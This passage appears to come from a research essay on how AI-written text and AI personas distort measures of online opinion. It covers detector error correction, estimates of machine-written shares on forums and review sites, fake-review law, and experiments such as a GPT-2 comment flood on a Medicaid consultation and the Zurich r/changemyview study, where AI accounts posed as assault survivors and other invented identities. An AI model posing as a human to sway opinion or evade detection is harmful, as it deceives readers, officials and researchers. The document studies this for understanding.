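In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, written in October, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but holds that their effect on public opinion is still in question. The evidence from these networks seems to support that view, since engagement is mostly low and even high engagement would not show that anyone changed their mind. But as with OpenAI's cases, posts that persuade nobody can still distort counts of opinion online.

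Linvill and Warren, of the Clemson study, have since measured how much of the discussion on X a campaign's stories can make up. They tracked 11 false stories about Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, that a Russian campaign spread through paid influencers, including one that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. In the week after each story appeared, posts about it made up on average 8% of all posts on X about Zelensky. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), an interview by Dean Jackson, Linvill said such a campaign can work by misleading policymakers about what people believe.

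The 8% measures attention, not agreement. It includes real people who repeated the story without knowing where it came from, so removing every fake account would leave some of the distortion. The study shows that an operator can change what people appear to care about without changing their opinions, but it doesn't show that any policymaker was misled.

### What outsiders can no longer see

Investigators find the networks that make mistakes or behave in familiar ways. Even very busy networks can escape for a long time, and quieter ones would presumably last longer. According to AFP's *'Sleeper agent' bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* (2024), the American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, said in October 2024 that nearly 1,200 apparently pro-Russian accounts had evaded detection for years despite posting more than 100 million times.

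In Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), Linvill said that bots were still a small percentage of the accounts posting about politics, and that anyone you argue with is "probably a real person". He was very likely right in 2024, but his remark gives limited reassurance because a count of detected bots is again only a lower limit on ε.

Platforms have also made it harder to look for these networks. Meta published threat reports every quarter until May 2025, but it lists no other until December and now calls them semiannual. Jackson noted in the interview with Linvill and Warren that researchers face higher costs and more obstacles on X than they did when the site was Twitter. Yang and Menczer could search Twitter's archive for an exact phrase, then download up to 200 tweets from each suspected account along with lists of its followers. They needed those lists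 to show that the fox8 accounts formed a cluster.

For the Zelensky study, Warren and his colleagues relied mainly on commercial tools that count messages containing chosen words but often don't show the messages. They also read a large sample in full to check their interpretation of the counts. The method worked because almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before the Russians did. Word counts can't distinguish personas that praise a candidate from the candidate's real supporters, because both use the same words. A count of posts about Trump in 2024 would have included thousands of replies from the Clemson network, with nothing to indicate that one operator controlled the accounts.

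## How much text on forums and review sites is machine-written

Yang and Menczer could connect the fox8 accounts only because those accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals. But researchers can estimate how much of a forum's text comes from language models without identifying any account or classifying any particular post correctly, as long as they know how often their methods are wrong.

### Correcting a detector's count

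A detector is a program that labels a text as human or machine-written. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags by mistake. The flagged texts therefore include both kinds:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

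Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 5% of the posts on a forum. If its false positive rate is 1%, about 4.5% of the posts are machine-written, but if the rate is 4%, only about 1.2% are. If the rate is above 5%, the formula gives a negative share, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. A negative result often means that the false positive rate came from tests on the wrong kind of text.

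The false-positive rate varies between groups of writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users, though some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written. If the gap is real, a researcher who used the general false-positive rate to correct results from a forum for autistic people would estimate that about 0.5% of the text was machine-written even if none was.

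Missing machine-written posts causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns automated checks on AI agents, warns that a flagged share near zero reveals almost nothing if the checker misses most cases. A detector that catches a fifth of machine-written posts and never flags a human one would flag 1% of posts on a forum where 5% are machine-written.

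### Estimating from word frequencies

The other method estimates the machine-written share from word frequencies, without labeling any texts. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the sentences people wrote before ChatGPT and in 5% of the sentences a model writes on the same subjects. The detector formula applies here too, with the word treated as a very inaccurate detector. If the word appears in 2% of this year's sentences, a model probably wrote a quarter of all this year's sentences, since (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) is 25%.

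*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) combines evidence from many words, because an estimate based on one would be fragile. It treats a collection of texts as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where P describes how likely people are to write each piece of text, Q describes how likely a model is to write it, and α is the machine-written share. The estimate is the value of α that makes the observed texts most probable. If P and Q are right, more text makes the estimate more precise. But P comes from older writing, so if people have since picked up phrases from chatbots, the method will count some of their sentences as machine-written, however much text it uses.

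Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the method to 687,241 complaints Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. By August 2024, a model had written or substantially changed about 17.7% of the text. The figure was 23.8% for corporate press releases on one distribution service and 13.7% for United Nations press releases, both in the third quarter of 2024. For job advertisements from small firms, it ranged from about 5% to 10% in late 2023.

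Liang and colleagues also tested the method on mixtures with known shares of machine-written text. For complaints, the method overestimated the share by about two points each time, for example estimating 12.2% when the true share was 10%. The true share behind the 17.7% estimate may therefore be closer to 16%. They nevertheless call their figures a lower bound, because the method misses machine text that a person has heavily edited. Both errors are plausible, and nobody knows which is larger.

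Some of the differences between states are hard to explain. The estimate was 29.2% in Arkansas and 2.6% in West Virginia. Liang and colleagues suggest that small samples may be part of the reason, but Arkansas had 7,376 complaints and West Virginia 2,010, enough to keep ordinary sampling error to a percentage point or two. Perhaps a few people or firms filed many similar complaints in some states, which would make those complaints less independent.

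### Medium, Quora and Reddit

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of social sites. The researchers trained a detector and ran it on about 2.4 million articles, answers and comments written since January 2022. The last column below shows their figures adjusted with the correction formula, assuming that the detector catches 98% of machine-written text, roughly its score on test data.

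| Site and date | Flagged | False positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, October 2024 | 37.0% | 1.8% | 36.6% |
| Quora, August 2023 (peak) | 39.0% | 1.4% | 38.9% |
| Quora, autumn 2024 | 19.8% | 1.4% | 19.1% |
| Reddit, July 2024 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The correction barely changes the figures for Medium and Quora, but it cuts the Reddit figure by two thirds, to 0.8%. Even that figure is uncertain, because before ChatGPT the detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit comments, less than its supposed false positive rate of 1.7%. Using 1.3% as the false positive rate raises the estimated machine-written share to about 1.2%. Either way, Reddit had very little machine-written text that this detector could recognise.

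In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked more closely at Reddit, running a different detector on comments from 51 large communities between 2022 and 2024. The highest monthly share of comments flagged as machine-written was 1.28% in r/politics (in September 2023), 6.33% in r/askscience and 8.46% in r/teenagers. Some of the flagged comments in r/teenagers predate ChatGPT, lack punctuation and are repetitive. La Cava and colleagues attribute these to early text generators, but they could also be human comments that the detector misclassified.

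The researchers set a very strict threshold to avoid false positives, and loosening it slightly doubled the estimate. They also tested only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words), because detectors do poorly on short texts. This excluded about three quarters of the comments. The operation in the Philippines that OpenAI called High Five mostly wrote comments of ten words or fewer, so this study would have missed them.

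Most posts on X and Bluesky are also short, so the share of machine-written text there is hard to measure. Nearly all the persona networks that OpenAI, Meta and outside researchers have described operated on X, Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. The best measurements therefore come from a site where investigators have reported few such networks.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, have more recent data, up to November 2025. They compared 26 communities that give practical advice, such as r/legaladvice, with hobby communities such as r/knitting. They measured how much each group's average detector score changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25, rather than labelling individual posts, so that any constant bias in a detector would cancel out. The share of machine-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than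 in the hobby communities. They found no extra increase in comments, although one of the two detectors had trouble recognising machine-written comments.

These figures are differences between two groups, so they would show no change if the share of machine-written posts had risen by ten percentage points in both. Still, the study is mildly good news for officials who read forums to discover problems. Posting in the advice communities held up after ChatGPT's release, and Ibrahim and Zaki rule out a fall of more than 3.4% in the first six months. The extra machine-written posts were too few to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

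Forums may have changed since 2024, because machine-written text on the wider web is growing faster. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. They corrected for detector errors, letting the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. The share rose by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Liang and colleagues had seen growth level off in 2024, and thought that most willing users might already have adopted the tools or that the text might have become harder to recognise. Web pages include a great deal of marketing, so the web figures aren't a substitute for measuring forums.

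### Reviews and their stars

Reviews come with a rating, so shoppers and firms can average them without reading them. The simplest estimates of how many reviews are machine-written come from companies that sell detectors. Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* reports that the company's detector flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews of best-selling products. Pangram also says that 74% of the flagged reviews gave five stars and 10% gave one star, compared with 21% of the human-written reviews that gave one star.

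Pangram benefits if people worry about machine-written reviews, and its figures aren't corrected for false positives. If the figures are right, removing every flagged review would change ratings only slightly, raising the share of one-star reviews from about 20.7% to 21%. The effect could be much larger for individual products. Fortune (2024) reported that another vendor, DoubleVerify, had found significant numbers of machine-written reviews for particular apps, including malicious apps that secretly played audio to defraud advertisers.

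Many of the reviews Pangram flagged carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge, according to Retail TouchPoints. Amazon gives the badge to reviews by customers who bought the product. But a seller can refund a buyer privately, and an honest buyer can ask ChatGPT for help, so a flagged review with the badge may or may not be sincere.

Independent evidence on ratings suggests the opposite. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied 13.8 million reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones in the week after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices in 2023 and 2024. They did not try to identify machine-written text. After these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and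 fewer five-star ratings. New models had a larger effect than price cuts.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms use AI mainly to attack competitors. This could be attractive because lowering a rival's average can take fewer fake reviews than raising one's own. If two hotels have 100 genuine reviews each, averaging 4.2 and 3.8 stars, the lower-rated hotel would need 50 fake five-star reviews to raise its own average to 4.2, but only 15 fake one-star reviews to pull its rival down to 3.8.

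Other explanations fit the data too. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that its filtering may catch self-promotion better than attacks. Real customers with a grievance might also write more complaints when a better model appears. One release on the study's list, from January 2024, was a model that turns text into numbers and can't write reviews. The shift in ratings is fairly good evidence that AI affected unverified reviews, but weaker evidence about who wrote them. The method also can't measure what share of reviews was machine-written.

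The Trustpilot data also don't show how much AI has weakened the link between stars and quality, because they contain no separate measure of how good the businesses are. The effect on ratings could change how firms rank against one another, because it was concentrated among firms with very few or very many reviews. If every firm had lost the same fraction of a star, customers could still tell which was better.

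AI can also affect ratings without writing any reviews. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the same hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia after one platform introduced AI-generated summaries of its reviews. Guests then wrote fewer strongly negative reviews, particularly of lower-status hotels. Perhaps they felt the summary had already made their point. If so, the ratings of the hotels that gave guests the most to complain about would be higher than those guests' experiences justify.

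### What the law counts as fake

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against fake reviews, effective that October. According to Inside Privacy, the rule prohibits fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, and reviews by company insiders or their relatives who hide the connection. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, according to a legal alert on Mondaq.

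Enforcement has been cautious. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) describes the letters as the FTC's first step in enforcing its consumer review rule. They relied on consumer complaints and on information from the companies themselves. They warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation but, Arnold & Porter (2026) notes, were not formal findings that anyone had broken the rule. In August 2026 KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) still presented the letters as a sign of tougher enforcement to come.

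None of these prohibitions depends on whether a machine wrote the review. In TechRadar, Pangram's chief executive complained that a British consumer protection act and the regulator's draft guidance on it don't mention AI either, and called for clarity on whether a review that looks machine-written counts as fake. It shouldn't, at least if the purpose is to protect shoppers from deception, because a guest who had a bad night and asked ChatGPT to describe it hasn't deceived anyone.

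### Why a machine-written share is not a contamination share

Someone counting opinions needs to know the contamination share, which is the share of voices that are fake. The legal test is close to this, but a detector measures something else.

| | States the poster's real view | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote or polished it | A customer has ChatGPT tidy up a sincere complaint | An AI persona praises a hotel |
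| Person wrote it | A guest types her own review | A paid reviewer praises a hotel he never visited |

A perfect detector would measure the machine-written share (the top row), not the contamination share (the right-hand column). In the Zhanggong archive, the machine-written share was 0% and the contamination share was 100%, because officials posing as citizens had written all the posts themselves. A model was involved in a sixth of the text in the complaints that Liang and colleagues studied, but nearly all of those complaints could have been sincere. Some detectors add to the confusion by design. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained theirs to classify human posts as AI text even if a model had only polished them.

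In general, if M is the machine-written share, g the fraction of machine-written voices that are fake, and h the fraction of human-written voices that are fake, then

ε = Mg + (1 − M)h

If 20% of posts are machine-written (M) and 5% of human-written posts are fake (h), the overall share of fake posts (ε) is 4% if all the machine-written posts are sincere and 14% if half of them are fake. Detectors estimate only M, so their results can't distinguish between these two cases.

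An estimate of M can still be useful, because the share of AI personas can't be larger than the share of machine-written voices. Suppose that 2.6% of commenters on r/politics were AI personas, twice the peak that La Cava and colleagues measured, and that there were no other fakes. Observed support of 60% would then mean real support between 59% and 62%. This would be reassuring if the detector caught nearly all machine-written text and short comments resembled long ones, but neither is certain.

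Counting opinions requires a share of people, but Liang and colleagues estimated a share of sentences, La Cava and colleagues a share of comments, and Visokay and colleagues a share of pages. On Reddit, about 2% of active users posted all the comments that La Cava and colleagues flagged, and flagged comments made up only about 10% to 40% of what those users posted. An account run entirely by a model should have a higher share, so most of these users may have been people who sometimes asked a model for help. However, a strict detector would miss many comments from a fully automated account.

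### Sincere speech in a model's words

Help with writing can make online speech better evidence by bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed silent, and an official who deleted every machine-worded complaint would lose their views. Liang and colleagues estimated that 19.9% of complaints were machine-written in areas with fewer college graduates, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. This difference between places may not hold between people, but it fits the idea that models help people who find formal writing difficult. *From Voice to Value* (2024) tested a tool that turns spoken opinions into written reviews. Users rated their satisfaction with the results 6.15 out of 7 on average, though some worried about the reviews' authenticity.

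AI assistance can also change whose opinions appear most often. Knight and Bart (2023) found in *Generative AI and User-Generated Content* that reviewers on Yelp and Amazon who used AI posted more content. If one diner writes six reviews with a model's help and another writes two without, an average of all reviews gives the first diner three times the influence, even if every review is honest.

The wording is a bigger problem for anyone trying to learn what people value. Suppose a resident tells a chatbot that she opposes a wind farm because of the noise, and asks for a letter to the council. The chatbot adds paragraphs about birds and house prices. She reads the letter, sees nothing wrong and sends it. The council can safely count her as an opponent, but it may conclude that she cares about birds. If 10% of objectors would mention birds unprompted, and a fifth of all objectors use a chatbot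 that always mentions them, 28% of the letters will mention birds. The council might then offer to move the turbines away from a nesting site, when most residents wanted them to be quieter.

Her signature on the letter, like one on a petition, is reasonable evidence that she accepts the argument. But it doesn't show how much weight she gives it, and values are mostly a matter of weight. With a form letter, the council could at least see that someone else had supplied the reasons.

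The same loss of detail could affect reviews. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) examines whether AI-assisted reviews make it harder for software to learn what individual customers like. Readers may notice something similar. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) found in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* that people gave lower quality ratings to reviews with detected AI use.

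Deleting machine-written text wouldn't fully restore people's own phrasing. After AI summaries appeared on the hotel site that Cheng and colleagues studied, inexperienced reviewers began to imitate the summaries. A detector might correctly label those reviews as human, even though the guests took their style, and perhaps their choice of what to mention, from a machine.

When someone writes a post with a language model's help, the specific details are more likely to come from that person than the general arguments are. If a complaint names the bank branch, the date and the fee, the customer probably supplied those facts, because the model had no other source for them. The model could have invented them, but a bank or regulator can check.

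## Experiments on whether people can tell, and whether simulated crowds change opinion

A regulator can check the date and the fee in a complaint, but most readers of online comments judge them by how they sound. Since 2019, researchers have been testing how well people can recognize language-model text this way. Other experiments examine the danger that a crowd of invented people changes what real people believe.

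### A consultation with more bots than people

One of the earliest tests took place on a live government website. In October 2019, Idaho was asking for federal permission to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments from similar consultations in 17 other states. He used it to generate 179,034 comments about Idaho, read about 2,000 of them, and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A bot submitted these over four days. After 897 comments, the website stopped accepting connections from Weiss's computer, so the bot sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt.

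The website received 1,810 comments, so at least 55% were machine-generated. Weiss estimated the cost at less than $100. He told the agency about his comments as soon as the consultation closed, and withdrew them.

He also asked 108 people, all of whom had passed a short test with obvious examples, to sort a sample of the comments into human and bot. They were right 49.6% of the time, and flagged 31% of the bot's comments and 33% of the others as the work of a bot. If the agency had deleted every comment that such judges flagged, the bot's share of the remaining comments would have risen slightly, to 56%.

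Most of the bot's comments opposed the work requirements because most of its training comments did, so they may not have changed the balance of support and opposition much. But if Weiss had submitted the same number of bot comments and selected only supportive ones, 55% of all comments would have been supportive even if every real commenter had been opposed.

One fake comment came from a "social worker" with 35 years' experience who described families that could not get to medical appointments. Another came from a supposed physician, and none of the judges who saw it thought a bot had written it. Officials who read comments to discover problems could have taken such invented details as fact, and that harm would not show up in any count. Weiss did not test this on officials. His judges were paid online workers, and he withdrew the comments before the agency had to decide what to make of them.

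### Letters to legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran an experiment on state legislators, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then used these letters to train GPT-3 to write more. They emailed 32,398 letters, some by the students and some by the model, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

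Legislators' offices answered the model's letters almost as often as the students', with an overall difference of 2 percentage points. Response rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the model's letters got fewer replies, by at most 4 points.

Kreps and Kriner reasoned, plausibly, that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic message. But some offices may send everyone a standard reply, and equal reply rates would then be weak evidence of what the staff believed. The 2-point difference could also matter more than it seems. If offices answered 16% of the students' letters and 14% of the model's, the model's letters got one-eighth fewer replies. A few legislators noticed mistakes, such as "Rebecca Johnson" calling herself a single father.

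For measuring public opinion, whether an office counts a letter also matters more than whether it replies. An office that logs its mail by issue counts a fake letter even if it never answers. GPT-3 wrote the fake letters with almost no human effort, but Kreps and Kriner point out that politicians have long taken the effort of writing a letter as a sign of how strongly people feel.

### Can readers of a thread do better?

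Comments and letters arrive one at a time, while a forum reader can compare many accounts and see how they respond to one another. This doesn't seem to help readers much in telling which accounts are run by language models.

Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024), in *LLMs Among Us*, put people and bots on a server running Mastodon, an open-source social network. They built ten personas on each of three language models, for a total of 30 bots, and recruited 36 people. The participants knew that some accounts were bots, but correctly identified other users as bots or people only 42% of the time. The choice of persona affected their judgments more than the choice of model.

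The 42% accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing, perhaps because the human participants were playing roles too. The researchers had assigned them personas in the same format as the bots' instructions, which may well have made them sound artificial. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, later showed threads from this experiment to 1,095 new readers, who also scored 42%. The larger sample makes the figure more precise, but the threads still contained people playing roles.

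Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, avoided the problem by using real Reddit conversations. They showed each one next to an AI-generated conversation about the same post, of the same length and structure, and asked which was human. The 203 participants chose correctly 61% of the time overall, 66% when the AI conversation came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but only 56% when it came from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. Neither model had instructions about personas. The task was also easier than ordinary reading, since participants knew that exactly one of the two conversations was real.

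In another recent test, people talked to AI agents in real time. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, assigned 786 people to group chats of three in which they solved a problem, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote something together. In some groups, one or two of the members were AI agents posing as people. Afterwards, participants labelled 31.7% of the agents as AI, but also 27.6% of the humans. Those who knew more about AI did no better. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly or sounded scripted, but neither was a reliable clue. Software could tell agents and humans apart very accurately from the same conversations, so they contained evidence that people didn't use.

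A warning beforehand may help in a private conversation. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies of how well people recognise AI-generated content, describes a study in which women who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. But the warned participants on Mastodon did badly, and someone reading a finished thread can't question its authors. In 17 of the 30 studies, researchers reported no confidence that people did better than chance.

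It is also unclear whether familiarity with social media helps people spot bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reports a five-day experiment with bots that adapted their behaviour. Twitter users scored higher than non-users, but the difference could easily have been chance. People over 35 did better than younger people, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

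Readers also cannot recognise AI-assisted speech. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models revise posts that people had written before 2020. The 214 readers were right 49% of the time about whether AI had altered a post, and on average trusted altered posts as much as the originals. Under one instruction, the models added an idea that the author had never mentioned, and readers rated those posts as more trustworthy. A council reading letters about a wind farm would probably be no better at noticing which residents had got their argument about birds from a chatbot.

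### What guessing costs

A reporter who quotes posts from a thread needs to be able to recognise fakes. If 10% of the posts come from personas and she picks five at random, she has a 41% chance of quoting at least one persona. Reading carefully would barely lower that risk if she is no better at spotting them than the participants in these experiments.

Readers also can't estimate the share of AI accounts by counting the accounts they suspect, because a slightly more suspicious group would get a very different estimate. With the error rates that Yan and colleagues measured, each extra percentage point of suspected accounts would raise the estimate by about 24 points.

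Readers with those error rates would mostly accuse real people. In a thread with 50 personas and 950 humans, they would suspect about 16 personas and 262 humans. Schroeder and colleagues worry that operators could exploit this by getting critics labelled as bots. A campaign could do that without running any personas, as long as readers know that personas exist.

All these experiments used models that are now outdated. Better models could eliminate the small advantage over chance that readers still had in some of the tests, though they can't push readers' accuracy much below chance. Weiss had to discard about half of the model output he read, and a current model would need far less editing.

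### Four months on r/changemyview

In the best-known test on an unsuspecting public, a University of Zurich team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview without telling the users or moderators. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had more than 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, writes that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, and that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

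The accounts used invented identities that suited their arguments. These included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, as reported in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

Posters on the forum award a "delta" to comments that change their view, even slightly, which makes deltas a convenient measure of persuasion. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compared three kinds of AI comment with a human baseline.

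| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the author's age, sex, politics and other traits, which another model guessed from old posts | 18% |
| Based only on the post | 17% |
| Written by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users' comments | 3% |

These figures are the source of the claim, repeated by PC Gamer and other outlets, that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. They also suggest that profiling each post's author made almost no difference, since tailored comments did only one point better than comments based on the post alone.

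The moderators told their users about the experiment in April 2025 and called it unauthorised. The users had not agreed to take part, and some had been arguing about painful subjects with AI-generated personas. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action. The University of Zurich told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published. The university stood by its approval of the study, but the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

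Without a published paper, outsiders can't check how the team calculated the rates. The comparison with humans is the weakest part, because a human baseline for the whole forum would include one-line jokes and replies that arrived after the original poster had left, whereas the bots always made a serious attempt. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people. mssv's *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality* (2025) adds that some of the accounts the bots persuaded may have been bots too. The draft gives some reason to believe that AI comments can persuade at least a few willing readers, but it doesn't show that AI is six times as persuasive as people.

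The experiment provides better evidence on whether people can tell that AI wrote a comment. Nobody disputes that dozens of AI accounts argued for four months in a closely moderated forum whose regular users examine arguments as a hobby. The team reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. That claim is also unpublished, but the moderators' surprise is consistent with it.

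The invented survivors could mislead anyone who reads forums for first-hand experience. A researcher who collected accounts of sexual assault from r/changemyview that winter could have included one that a model made up. But the experiment did not test whether a crowd of bots could make an opinion look popular, because the bots argued with post authors individually.

### Misread opinion and altered opinion

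A crowd of personas can both mislead observers about public opinion and change that opinion. Suppose 40% of a town supports a wind farm, as do 40% of the 1,000 residents who comment on it online. An operator then adds 500 supportive personas.

| Situation | Support in the thread | Support in a sound poll |
|---|---|---|
| Before the personas arrive | 40% | 40% |
| Personas arrive and persuade nobody | 60% | 40% |
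| Personas persuade one opponent in ten | 64% | 46% |
| The platform then deletes the personas | 46% | 46% |

If the personas persuade nobody, the observer has misread opinion, and a poll corrects the mistake as long as its own respondents are real people. If they persuade some of the opponents, the poll accurately records the rise in support to 46%, even though those people changed their minds partly because of fictitious neighbours.

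After the platform deletes the personas, the thread matches the poll, and an audit for fakes would find no problem in either. To measure the operator's effect on opinion, a researcher would need a poll from before the campaign and would still have to rule out other causes of the change.

Residents can also misread opinion. An opponent of the wind farm who sees the thread may keep her view but conclude that most of the town disagrees with her. A poll would miss this unless it also asked what people thought their neighbours wanted. Her mistake may lead her to stop speaking, or eventually to change her mind. Schroeder and colleagues expect this, since they hold that citizens update their opinions more on what their peers seem to believe than on evidence.

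### Do false majorities persuade?

Some experiments suggest that simulated crowds change opinion, at least a little. Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle showed pro-Russian astroturfed comments to some of the 2,353 participants in an experiment published in 2021. The comments changed readers' opinions and left them less certain. A warning that rebutted the specific arguments in advance protected people at first, but the protection had disappeared two weeks later. In a follow-up, Zerback and Töpfl found that such comments also distorted readers' impressions of public opinion.

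A comment contains an argument as well as evidence that somebody believes it, so these results don't show which of the two persuaded people. In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a sign of approval that contained no argument, by giving randomly chosen comments on a news site a single false up-vote. Those comments ended up with scores about 25% higher on average than comments left alone. False down-votes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. This is strong evidence that fake approval attracts real approval, but it doesn't show that fake approval changes people's minds about issues such as a war or a tax.

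Another way to isolate the effect of the number of speakers is to hold the arguments constant. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several that together said the same things. People who talked with several agents felt more pressure from the group and moved further towards its position. They knew they were talking to machines, so a group that passed for human might have had more influence. But a conversation with a few agents is also much more absorbing than a comment section, so comments might have less influence.

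A minority can sometimes change a whole group's behaviour, as Centola, Becker and colleagues showed in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They had online groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a person in a photograph, paying pairs of participants who chose the same one. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The rest of the group switched when the confederates made up about 25% of it, but not when they made up clearly less.

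To reach 25%, an operator needs one persona for every three real people. A forum with 60 active members would take 20 personas, which would cost little, while a national debate would take millions. But nobody in the experiment cared which name won, and everyone earned money by agreeing. A campaign might use this method to change what a community calls a policy. The 25% threshold probably doesn't apply to people's views on the policy itself, because they have reasons for those views and usually nobody pays them to agree with strangers.

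In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a similar game instead of people. The agents settled on shared names without central direction, and the group sometimes showed a preference that individual agents had not. A committed minority could overturn the choice, though the size it needed varied widely between models. These results concern models, so they can't show how a crowd affects human opinion, but they suggest that accounts in a forum full of agents could come to agree without any operator having planned it.

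AI participants can also change which subjects people raise. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) ran nine online discussions with 221 students over four days and added AI agents to some of them. Without agents, 63% of participants received no reply, compared with 27% when generic agents took part and 21% when the agents had personas. The students' own comments covered a wider range of ideas when agents were present. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, fell from 0.40 to about 0.30.

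This was probably an improvement for the students, and the agents were not promoting anything. But deleting every AI comment from those threads would still not recover the discussion the students would have had on their own. An operator with an agenda could presumably use the same effect to get real people talking about a chosen subject, and the comments left after deleting the AI ones would all be genuine, as they are after a harassment campaign.

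### The case for doubt

However, the best evidence about a real campaign comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), who found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian posts in 2016 and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They studied the Russian accounts that Schroeder and colleagues cite, linking the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to surveys the same people had answered during the election year. Most of the exposure was among strong Republicans, who had the least room to move in the direction the accounts were pushing. Posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians also far outnumbered the Russian posts.

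A study of this size can't rule out a small effect. A simple comparison between two halves of a sample of 1,500 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Following the same people over time narrows that margin, but elections can be decided by less than one point. The surveys covered people's own attitudes and votes, so the study offers little evidence on whether the accounts changed what Americans thought other Americans believed.

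Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They said that more misinformation would make little difference because people already see only a fraction of what exists, and demand limits how much they consume. They also said that higher-quality misinformation would add little because crude falsehoods already satisfy the people who want them. They were sceptical about personalised messages because there was little evidence that these persuade much better than ordinary ones.

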